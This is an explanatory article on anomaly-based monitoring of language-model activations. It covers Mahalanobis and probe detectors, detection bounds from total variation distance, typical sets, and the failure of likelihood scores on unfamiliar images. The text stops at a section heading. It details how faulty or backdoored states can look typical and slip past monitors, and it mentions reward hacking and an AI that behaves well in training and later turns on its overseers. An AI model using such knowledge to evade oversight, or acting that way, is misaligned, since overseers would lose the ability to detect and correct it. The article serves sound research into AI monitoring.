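# Abnormal internal states that look typical, and the limits of anomaly-based oversight

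## What does it mean to watch a model's internal states for anomalies?

Anomaly-based oversight is a way of supervising an AI system without knowing in advance how it will fail. An overseer records the system's internal states while it works normally, fits a statistical description to them, and flags new states that fit the description poorly. In a neural network, these states are the numbers it computes between input and output. Banks detect stolen cards in a similar way, comparing new purchases with a customer's usual spending because they can't list every kind of fraud. Overseers hope that a network will compute unusual numbers when it is about to mislead its user or follow an instruction that someone hid in it.

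Most monitors today work from outside the model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text that the other writes while planning. AISI's own tests indicate that several properties this arrangement depends on are weakening. That is a reason to examine internal states, though doing so may not reveal anything. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

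### Activations

A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token every layer receives a list of numbers from the layer below, does arithmetic on it and passes the updated list up. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation, or internal state. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, where inputs that the model processes similarly lie close together. A single entry rarely means anything to a human reader, but an anomaly detector doesn't need to interpret the entries because it uses only where the points usually fall.

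Someone still has to choose which layers and tokens to record. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses one middle-to-late layer at the last token of the model's response. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses all the layers at the last token of the prompt. Recording at the end of the prompt allows the overseer to stop an answer before it begins, whereas waiting until the response is complete gives the overseer more information.

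### Building a detector

Min and colleagues build their detector from a reference set of inputs from operation that they believe to be normal, in this case 200 ordinary instructions. They run the model on each one and record the change in its internal state from each layer to the next (many other designs use the state itself). For each of the 4,096 entries, they then compute the mean and standard deviation over the 200 examples, and use these to describe what is normal. A new prompt gets a score at each layer, which is higher the more standard deviations its entries lie from their means. A second step of the same kind combines the layer scores into one number, allowing for layers whose scores tend to rise together.

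To set the threshold, Min and colleagues score each reference example with the merging step refitted to the other 199, then take the 90th percentile of these scores. If a new prompt scores higher, the system withholds its answer and returns a safe fallback message. By design, this should happen for about one normal prompt in ten. In their tests on models with a planted hidden behaviour (a backdoor), it happened for 12 to 16 per cent of normal prompts.

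The rule is fitted to the reference set alone, without any examples of misbehaviour, which makes it an anomaly detector in the sense used here.

The score is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the reference mean in units of the reference data's own spread. For an activation *x*,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where μ is the mean of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. Take an activation with only two entries. The first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the second averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two vary independently. The state (16, 2) is then 6/3 = 2 units from the mean, and the state (10, 4) is 2/0.5 = 4 units away. A ruler would put them in the opposite order, at 6 and 2. The formula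 gives weight to small movements in entries that hardly ever move, and these are the entries in which Min and colleagues found the most telling shifts. An early application to image classifiers, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), already reported that the Mahalanobis distance picked out unfamiliar images better than the plain Euclidean one.

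The covariances matter too. Suppose two entries each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The state (1, 1) then lies about 1.0 from the mean, and (1, −1) about 4.5. Each entry of the second state is ordinary, but the combination is unusual. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 entries has more than eight million separate values, far too many to estimate from 200 examples. Min and colleagues keep only the spread of each entry within a layer, and a rule of that kind gives both states the same score, about 1.4. Chen and colleagues tested the same distance with some 206,000 reference examples per model, which was enough to use the full matrix.

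Other methods describe normal operation differently. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a second, publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small body of harmless text, then uses the remaining mismatch on a new prompt as that prompt's anomaly score. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares AI agents' actions instead of activations and shows human reviewers the most distinctive actions first. All these methods share the same logic and depend on a good sample of normal cases.

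### Measuring a detector

Suppose an overseer tests a detector on ten normal cases and five failures. The normal cases score 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.1, and the failures score 1.0, 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. If scores above 2.0 raise an alarm, the detector flags two of the ten normal cases (a false-positive rate of 20 per cent) and three of the five failures (a detection rate of 60 per cent). Raising the threshold to 3.0 halves the false alarms, but the detector then catches only two failures. To catch all five, the overseer would have to set the threshold just below 1.0, which would also flag seven of the ten normal cases.

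AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes all these trade-offs in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Here the failure scores higher in 39 of the 50 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

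A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most failures at a low false-positive rate, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would accept. Chen and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to Llama-3-8B, counting harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks as failures. It reached an average AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 41 per cent of the failures at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

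### Why not look for the failure directly?

The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to recognise one named property. Chen and colleagues trained one for comparison, and on the same model it reached an AUROC of 0.972 and caught 90.5 per cent of the failures at the same 5 per cent false-positive rate. A probe is therefore much better where good labels exist. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing its task.

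The problem is failures that nobody has labelled. Chen and colleagues point to new attacks and to harmful behaviours missing from any training set. Erik Jenner, who works on detecting anomalies inside networks, is concerned with rarer and worse cases, such as an AI that performs well throughout training for instrumental reasons and turns on its overseers once it can succeed. He notes that the task would be ordinary supervised learning if such cases came with labels. No such labels exist, and waiting to collect some would defeat the purpose. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) calls this the online setting, in which the detector learns only from trusted data and has to catch a failure the first time it occurs.

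Reliable labels are also hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A probe trained on that model might then miss strategic deception.

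An overseer can build an anomaly detector without examples of failure but needs them to measure its detection rate. Every AUROC in this field was measured on known failures, and expecting a detector to do as well on unseen ones is a further assumption.

### Two claims in one premise

Johnston and colleagues hypothesize that anomalous cases produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. Oversight needs both this assumption and a second one, and it helps to distinguish them.

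*Failures produce unusual states.* If this is false, the monitor stays silent while the system fails.

*Unusual states are worth investigating.* If this is false, the monitor raises alarms over nothing, and sooner or later people stop responding to them.

Either claim can hold without the other. Chen and colleagues ran a test that bears on the second. One of their detectors sorts the reference activations into clusters and scores a new activation by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. On Llama-3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.937 when the harmless test cases resembled the reference set. When they added two kinds of harmless text that the reference set did not contain, the AUROC fell to 0.712. Across six models, the AUROC with the added text ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. At 0.265, a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one only about a quarter of the time, so an overseer who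 followed the alarms would mostly be reading harmless material. Adjusting the scores with 1 per cent of the harmful data and 1 per cent of the new harmless data raised the AUROC above 0.96 on all six models. This adjustment needs little data and is probably practical, but it uses labelled failures, which are not available for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

### Four things that can be unusual

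The word "anomaly" is also ambiguous, since the unusual thing may be the input, the activation, the mechanism (how the model arrives at its output) or the behaviour. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), separates these with a thought experiment. It involves a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that receives a description of the situation and predicts what the cameras will show. On a normal night, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there.

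Now suppose a thief tampers with the cameras so that they keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The model's behaviour is ordinary, because it predicts the same picture as before. The input may also look ordinary if the tampering is one detail in a long description. The mechanism is new, since the picture now depends on what the thief did to the cameras and no longer on the diamond. The activation may or may not be unusual, depending on whether the model's representation of the tampering moves the recorded point further than it moves between one normal night and another.

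Suppose instead that the owner has the vault painted bright yellow. This input is new to the model, and the activation could well be far from the reference mean, even though nothing is wrong and the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. A monitor that reads activations might therefore flag the paint and miss the theft. ARC allows that a model can behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. Its proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to flag the new mechanism itself. But "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, as Jenner concedes, and much of the experimental work uses activations as a stand-in.

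A similar caution applies to the term out-of-distribution (OOD), which describes an input from a different source than the reference or training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may be a rare case from the usual source. Conversely, an OOD input can produce features just like those of familiar inputs.

### Score overlap and state overlap

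A detector can miss a failure for two different reasons. In *score overlap*, the detector gives failures and normal cases the same scores, though another function of the same activations might separate them. For example, a rule that ignores correlations gives the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) above the same score, while a rule that uses the full covariance matrix separates them. Distance from a mean reduces thousands of numbers to one, so a faulty state can easily have a normal distance (the theory of typical sets explains why this is so common in high dimensions). In *state overlap*, failures and normal cases have the same distribution of activations, so no detector can separate them using those activations, no matter how many labeled examples its builders had.

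One can put a number on how much overlap a detector faces. Pick any region of the space of activations. Some share of failures falls inside it, and some share of normal cases does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between these two shares that any region can produce. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and 1 when some region holds all the failures and no normal cases. Now, a detector with a fixed threshold is itself such a region, namely the set of activations that set off the alarm. Its detection rate is the share of failures inside and its false-positive rate is the share of normal cases inside, so

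$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; TV(P_{\text{normal}}, P_{\text{failure}}).$$

This is a standard result about hypothesis tests. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to bound what an attacker can learn from a generative model. The argument holds regardless of how the detector works or who trained it.

Suppose that activations come in three kinds, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for normal cases and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for failures. Flagging only the third kind gives the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is the total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions. A detector that tolerates 10 per cent false positives can catch at most 30 per cent of failures. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an upper bound on the AUROC of ½ +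 TV − TV²/2, which is 0.68 here. If the TV distance is zero, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than flagging cases at random.

The bound also implies that the distance must be at least as large as any detector's gap between true and false positive rates. Chen and colleagues' probe caught 90.5 per cent of failures at 5 per cent false positives, so the average distance for those failures is at least 0.85. The Mahalanobis distance had a gap of only 0.36 on the same model. Most of its misses therefore came from overlap in its scores, even though the activations contained the information needed to do better.

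Failing to detect an anomaly proves much less than detecting one. In experiments by Min and colleagues, two of the fine-tuned models had backdoors that got past the detector about 77 per cent of the time, and the best AUROC at any single layer was only 0.67. Min and colleagues describe the states with and without the trigger as nearly overlapping, which is plausible, since these models also misbehaved on clean inputs. But an AUROC of 0.67 for one kind of score shows only that the scores overlap, not that the states do. Li and colleagues use a stronger test on image models. They train a linear classifier on examples of both normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) features and treat its errors as irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might still separate features that the linear one can't.

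State overlap depends on what the monitor reads. Processing a recorded activation further can't increase the total variation distance, but recording another layer or more cases can. If one activation gives a distance of 0.2, then 200 independent ones, all from the failing process, give at least 0.96, by an inequality in the same work on AI-written text. An overseer who can watch a fault recur therefore has a much easier task than one who must catch it the first time. However, successive states within one conversation are far from independent, and if the distance for each independent activation is exactly zero, repetition won't increase it.

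## What is a typical set, and why can a fault lie inside one?

An anomaly detector needs a definition of "normal", which could mean either highly probable or similar to what the source usually produces. Information theorists call the set of outcomes that fit the second definition the typical set. In high dimensions, the most probable outcome often falls outside this set, so the two definitions disagree.

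### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, because each tail replaces a factor of 0.9 with a factor of 0.1. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of getting one of them is 13 per cent.

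The formal definition uses the negative log-probability of a sequence, which measures how surprising it is. Averaged over everything the source might produce, the surprise per toss is the entropy, *H*. For this coin it is 0.325 nats (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the standard textbook definition. A sequence of length *N* belongs to the typical set if

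$$H-\epsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) \;\le\; H+\epsilon$$

where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and 100 tosses, the typical sequences are those with 6 to 14 tails. They make up only about 4 in every 100 trillion possible sequences, yet they hold 87 per cent of the probability. All heads has a surprise of 0.105 nats per toss, well under the lower limit of 0.225, so it isn't typical. It is too predictable.

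The asymptotic equipartition property is the tendency of the surprise per toss to approach the entropy as the sequence gets longer. Nearly all the probability therefore ends up in the typical set, however small the tolerance. With 1,000 tosses and the same ε, the set holds more than 99.99 per cent of the probability. The property follows from the law of large numbers, because the total surprise is a sum of independent contributions, one from each toss.

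### A Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions

The same thing happens with continuous numbers. Suppose that the 4,096 entries of an activation are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This covers more cases than it seems to, because a suitable change of coordinates turns any Gaussian with a full covariance matrix into this one. The Mahalanobis distance then becomes the ordinary distance from the centre. With *d* for the number of entries, the log-density is

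$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

and it is highest at the centre, where every entry equals its mean.

Samples lie far from the centre, at a distance of about 64. The squared distance is the sum of 4,096 squared entries. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 4,096, variance 8,192 and standard deviation 90.5. The square root of 4,096 is 64. Near that radius, a change of 1 in the distance changes its square by about 128, so the standard deviation of the distance is about 90.5/128, or 0.7. About 99 per cent of samples lie between 62.2 and 65.8 from the centre, and fewer than one in a hundred million lies closer than 60.

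As dimensions are added, the width of this shell approaches 3.642, according to *Concentration of measure and typical sets*, a thread on a statistics forum. The shell gets thinner only relative to its radius, which keeps growing.

Samples rarely fall in the region where the density is highest because that region, close to the centre, has almost no volume. A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, explains this by multiplying density by volume. Suppose two equally thin shells lie at radius 32 and radius 64. Doubling the radius multiplies the shell's volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, which is about e²⁸³⁸, while the density falls by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶. The outer shell therefore holds about e¹³⁰² times as much probability.

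The log-density is 4,096/2 = 2,048 nats higher at the centre than on the shell, which makes the centre about 10⁸⁸⁹ times as dense. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian over images whose mean is a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density of any image, but no sample looks like it.

### The most normal point of all

On this Gaussian, a Mahalanobis detector with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would have its threshold at about 65.2. A state at the reference mean scores 0, the lowest possible, so the detector ranks it as the most normal state even though the source would practically never produce it. A threshold on density has the same flaw, because the log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance.

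Suppose that a fault damps the network, so that every entry strays 10 per cent less from its mean than it should. The faulty states then lie about 57.6 from the centre, nine spreads below the shell. Nearly all of them score lower than every normal state, so the detector's AUROC is close to 0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Checking for distances that are too small as well as too large would easily reveal the fault.

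Density models learned from data have the same weakness. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that an out-of-distribution sample closer to the peak gets a higher likelihood than typical in-distribution data. It adds that such samples can get a higher likelihood than the training data if they are closer to the peak in the low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood. This is one proposed explanation for why likelihood fails on images.

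One fix is to flag states whose log-probability is either unusually high or unusually low, which is the idea behind the typicality test. This would catch both the centre and the damped network, but it would still miss any fault that doesn't change the log-probability.

### Faults on the shell

For the Gaussian above, whether a state is in the typical set depends only on its distance from the centre, so every state at distance 64 is in the set, whatever its direction. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, construct an extreme case, a state whose entries repeat a single pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. With 4,096 entries, its squared distance from the centre is exactly 4,096, so it lies in the middle of the shell. No typicality test based on distance can flag it, but comparing each entry with the one two places later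 would reveal the repetition.

A plausible fault would be subtler. Let it shift one entry of the 4,096 by three standard deviations and leave the rest alone. The average squared distance rises by 3² = 9, from 4,096 to 4,105, while its ordinary spread is about 90. The difference between the squared distances of a random faulty state and a random normal one has mean 9 and standard deviation of about 128 (both states vary), so the AUROC is

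$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{128}\right) \approx 0.53$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A probe that reads only the affected entry compares a normal variable centred on 3 with one centred on 0, and its AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the distance detector catches about 6 per cent of the faults and the probe about 91 per cent.

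The distance detector's scores for normal and faulty activations overlap, even though the activations themselves overlap little. The total variation distance between them is 0.87, so the recorded activations contain enough information to tell the two apart in most cases. The detector loses this information because it adds the one informative entry to 4,095 uninformative ones.

Geometrically, the shift moves the state sideways. A fixed direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the line from the centre to a random point on the shell. A step of 3 at right angles to a line of length 64 gives a new distance of √4,105, or 64.07, and the change is a tenth of the ordinary spread. Dimension matters a great deal here:

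| Number of entries | AUROC of the distance detector | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

For the distance detector to match the probe's 0.98 at 4,096 entries, the shift would have to be about 17 standard deviations.

Checking each entry separately doesn't help an overseer much with a shift of this size. Among 4,096 independent, normally distributed entries, about 11 lie more than three standard deviations from their means in any ordinary state, so one more goes unnoticed. The probe works because its builders used labelled failures to learn which entry to read, and an overseer waiting for the first failure has no such examples to learn from.

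Nalisnick and colleagues state that their test, given enough data, can tell another source apart from the model unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's. They add that a higher-entropy model has a larger typical set, which is more likely to contain the other source's. A monitor for a general-purpose assistant, whose normal work ranges from poetry to accounting, should therefore have this problem more often than a monitor for a system with one narrow task.

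### Do real activations look like this?

Some measurements support the Gaussian approximation. *Expected Attention* (2025), which uses it to compress a language model's working memory, finds that the distributions of hidden states are mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. In *ICA Lens* (2026), Liu and Han took a million activations per layer from each of three small language models, scaled them to equal length and projected them onto random directions. The projections were close to Gaussian.

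That is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a random direction mixes hundreds or thousands of entries, and sums of many parts tend towards a Gaussian even if the parts are far from Gaussian. Liu and Han then searched for the least Gaussian directions and found very heavy-tailed ones. One of them responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 298, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. Annotators could give a working label to 142 of 150 randomly chosen directions of this type. The Gaussian therefore fits badly along many of the directions that have a recognisable meaning, and a fault with its own meaning may well lie along one of them.

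Individual entries can be extreme too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance there. An unscaled distance then mostly measures those directions, so it no longer sums the many comparable terms that would produce a thin shell. Redesigning the network may not remove the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when two small models were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, intended to make these outliers unnecessary, the outliers reappeared inside that channel.

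Activations also use their dimensions unevenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single layer of a Llama model adds to the running state is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The example changes little with 600 dimensions. The shell has a radius of 24.5, the log density is still 300 nats higher at the centre than on the shell, and the three-standard-deviation shift gives the distance detector an AUROC of 0.57.

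Heavy tails make the distance detector less effective. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the reference data equals the number of dimensions for any distribution, but the spread around that average depends on the tails. If the entries were independent with an excess kurtosis of 10, the spread would rise from 90 to about 220, and the AUROC in the example would fall to 0.51. The Gaussian calculation may therefore overstate how well the detector works.

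A detector can still be useful when its assumptions are rough. *EigenTrack* (2025) assumes that the entries average about zero and are only weakly correlated, which seems inconsistent with the outliers just described. It uses these assumptions to predict what pure noise would look like, then measures how far a stretch of activations departs from that prediction. In its experiments, anomalous text came closer to the noise baseline than factual text did, so an overseer who expected failures to look more extreme than normal operation would have been wrong about the direction of the difference.

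### Many regions instead of one cloud

A more serious objection is that activations may not form a single cloud. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussian regions to 100 million activations from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region has its own centre and ten directions along which it mainly varies. Some regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National" in its various uses, while others cover a broad theme such as film genres. If activations are spread across many regions, their overall mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a detector that measures distance from the mean would still rate that empty space as the most typical.

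The typical set is harder to define when normal operation alternates between two regions. If the second region is 10 per cent narrower than the first in each of 4,096 dimensions, its typical log-density is about 430 nats higher, while the spread within each region is only about 45 nats. The log-densities therefore form two separate bands, with the average in the gap between them, and a set defined by closeness to that average would contain almost no samples. Wang and colleagues write that the concentration results they know of cover only special families of distributions, which leave out many that arise in practice.

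Regions can also help the overseer. A shift of three standard deviations across all activations might be 15 standard deviations within a region that is five times narrower in that direction. A detector that measured deviations within the region would then reach an AUROC of about 0.96. The figure of 0.53 comes from one detector on one simple distribution, and a detector with a better description of normal operation could do much better.

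Chen and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B hint at the same complexity. Under the Gaussian picture, the Mahalanobis distance could reach its AUROC of 0.913 only if the failures were shifted by about 13 standard deviations. A probe would separate such failures almost perfectly, but the measured probe reached only 0.972. Some harmful cases probably lay far from normal operation while others barely moved, which a single shift can't represent.

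### Learning the distribution from data

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape in advance. The researchers train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. During training, the researchers blend each activation with random noise, and the network learns to predict how to undo the blending. Applying the trained network repeatedly to pure noise then produces new, artificial activations.

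Luo and colleagues tested the fit by comparing 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, where lower is better. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the distance was 5.93, against 2.60 between two samples of real activations, so the match is fairly close but has a visible gap. However, the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also score well. In a more demanding test, they replaced real activations in the running language model with versions that the diffusion model had partly noised and then restored. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts. Fits of this kind are likely to improve, since in the smaller Llama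 the remaining gap to the estimated minimum loss halved with every 60-fold increase in computing power.

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether a fault can look typical. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can push it towards a trait, but a strong push garbles the text. The researchers pushed Llama towards an "evil" persona in this way, then used the diffusion model to move the altered activations back towards the distribution it had learned. The text became more fluent at a given strength of the trait, but the persona remained. The evidence is indirect because it consists of another model's ratings of the text, not anomaly scores for the corrected states. Still, it suggests that garbling is easier to detect from the distribution of activations than malice is.

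Luo and colleagues propose that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but leave this for future work. Their model treats each token's activation on its own, without the text that led to it. A monitor built this way could detect a state that would be strange in any context, but it would have no basis for flagging a state that is common in crime fiction when it appears in a medical consultation.

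## Why did generative models rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones?

One obstacle to using neural networks in industry was that engineers had trouble demonstrating that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, where its inputs might differ from its training data. Christopher Bishop addressed this problem in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which related the reliability of a network's outputs to the novelty of its inputs and tested a measure of novelty on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. The simplest version of the idea is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction for any input to which that model assigns too low a density.

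There is a good argument for using density to detect unfamiliar inputs. A density has to add up to one over all possible inputs, so when training raises it for familiar inputs, less should be left for everything else. By 2018 neural networks could model the density of whole images and generate realistic new ones, and many researchers expected these generative models to be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

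### The 2018 experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested that expectation on three kinds of model. Glow is a normalizing flow, which converts an image by reversible steps into a list of numbers that should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it.

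They trained each model on one set of images, then used it to score images of the same size from an unfamiliar set. Models trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) scored SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), and models trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) scored MNIST (handwritten digits).

The scores are in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives an image, divided by the number of values in the image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images each have 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours = 3,072 values. A lower score means a more likely image. A model that had learned nothing and treated all 256 brightness levels as equally likely would score 8. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) relates this score to file compression,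 since a compressor built on the model can store an image in about that many bits per value.

Glow gave these averages:

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar set (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Plain image (grey; black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

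The model needed about 3,300 fewer bits to encode an image of a house number than a new photograph, so it rated the house number as roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times more likely. Bishop's approach requires unfamiliar images to be rated less likely than familiar ones, but the model did this only for the noise.

The whole distribution of scores had shifted, not just the scores of a few odd images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, later measured an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, which means house numbers nearly always looked less anomalous than photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with the PixelCNN and the VAE, and with Glow models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows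 made almost no difference. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped either, since the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

The effect occurs in only one direction. When Glow trains on house numbers, it correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.991 for that case. An overseer can't repair the detector by flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones, because it would then miss every unfamiliar set it now catches.

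Better models haven't removed the problem. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.064 for detecting images of house numbers. Li and colleagues compared flows of various sizes and found that how well a flow modelled its training images had little to do with how well it detected unfamiliar ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still listed the reversal as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores.

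Kamkari and colleagues stress a second oddity, that the models never generate the unfamiliar images they rate as more likely. A flow trained on pictures of clothing generates pictures that look like clothing, but assigns them a lower likelihood than it assigns to handwritten digits.

### Volume and variance

A flow's likelihood is exact, so Nalisnick and colleagues could split it into two parts using the change-of-variables formula:

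$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here *f* is the transformation from an image *x* to its list of numbers, and *p_z* is the Gaussian density of that list. The last term, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches the space around the image. If *f* doubles distances in one direction, the probability near *x* spreads over twice the volume after the transformation, so the density at *x* must be twice the Gaussian density at *f(x)*. Doubling distances in all 3,072 directions would add 3,072 bits to the log density.

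The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as it should be for unfamiliar images. But the volume term was clearly higher, by enough to make the total likelihood higher too. The volume term was also suspect because it rewards a flow for sensitivity to small changes in the image, which many established training methods penalise.

Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version of Glow without the scaling operations that make the stretching differ from image to image. In this constant-volume flow, the volume term is the same for every image, but the model still rated house numbers as more likely than photographs. The difference must therefore come from the Gaussian term, which means that the house numbers must on average lie closer to the centre of the Gaussian than the training images do.

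Their explanation for this relies on variance and curvature. They approximate the log-likelihood near an average image *x₀* by a quadratic function. If both sets have the same mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}}-\Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\right\}$$

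The second derivative is the curvature, which describes how fast the log-likelihood falls as one moves away from *x₀*, and each Σ describes how widely a set of images spreads around it. If the likelihood falls in every direction, the set that spreads less gets the higher average. For the constant-volume flow, and treating the pixels as uncorrelated, the difference becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

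where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and the α's depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10, summed over all pixel positions, exceeds that of SVHN in each colour channel. Squares can't be negative, so the approximation favours house numbers whatever weights the network learns.

Two further observations are consistent with this. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both sets. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour sets compared, and a model trained on it gave the others a higher likelihood than ImageNet itself.

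But low variance doesn't always make images more likely. Suppose grey images have independent random noise in every value, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range. Their summed variance is about 10 per channel, compared with about 60 for CIFAR-10, so the formula predicts that they are far more likely than photographs. However, noise of this strength has an entropy of about 6.7 bits per value, and no model can average fewer bits than that. The formula fails here because it ignores correlations between pixels, which matter a great deal in photographs.

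### Simple images need fewer bits

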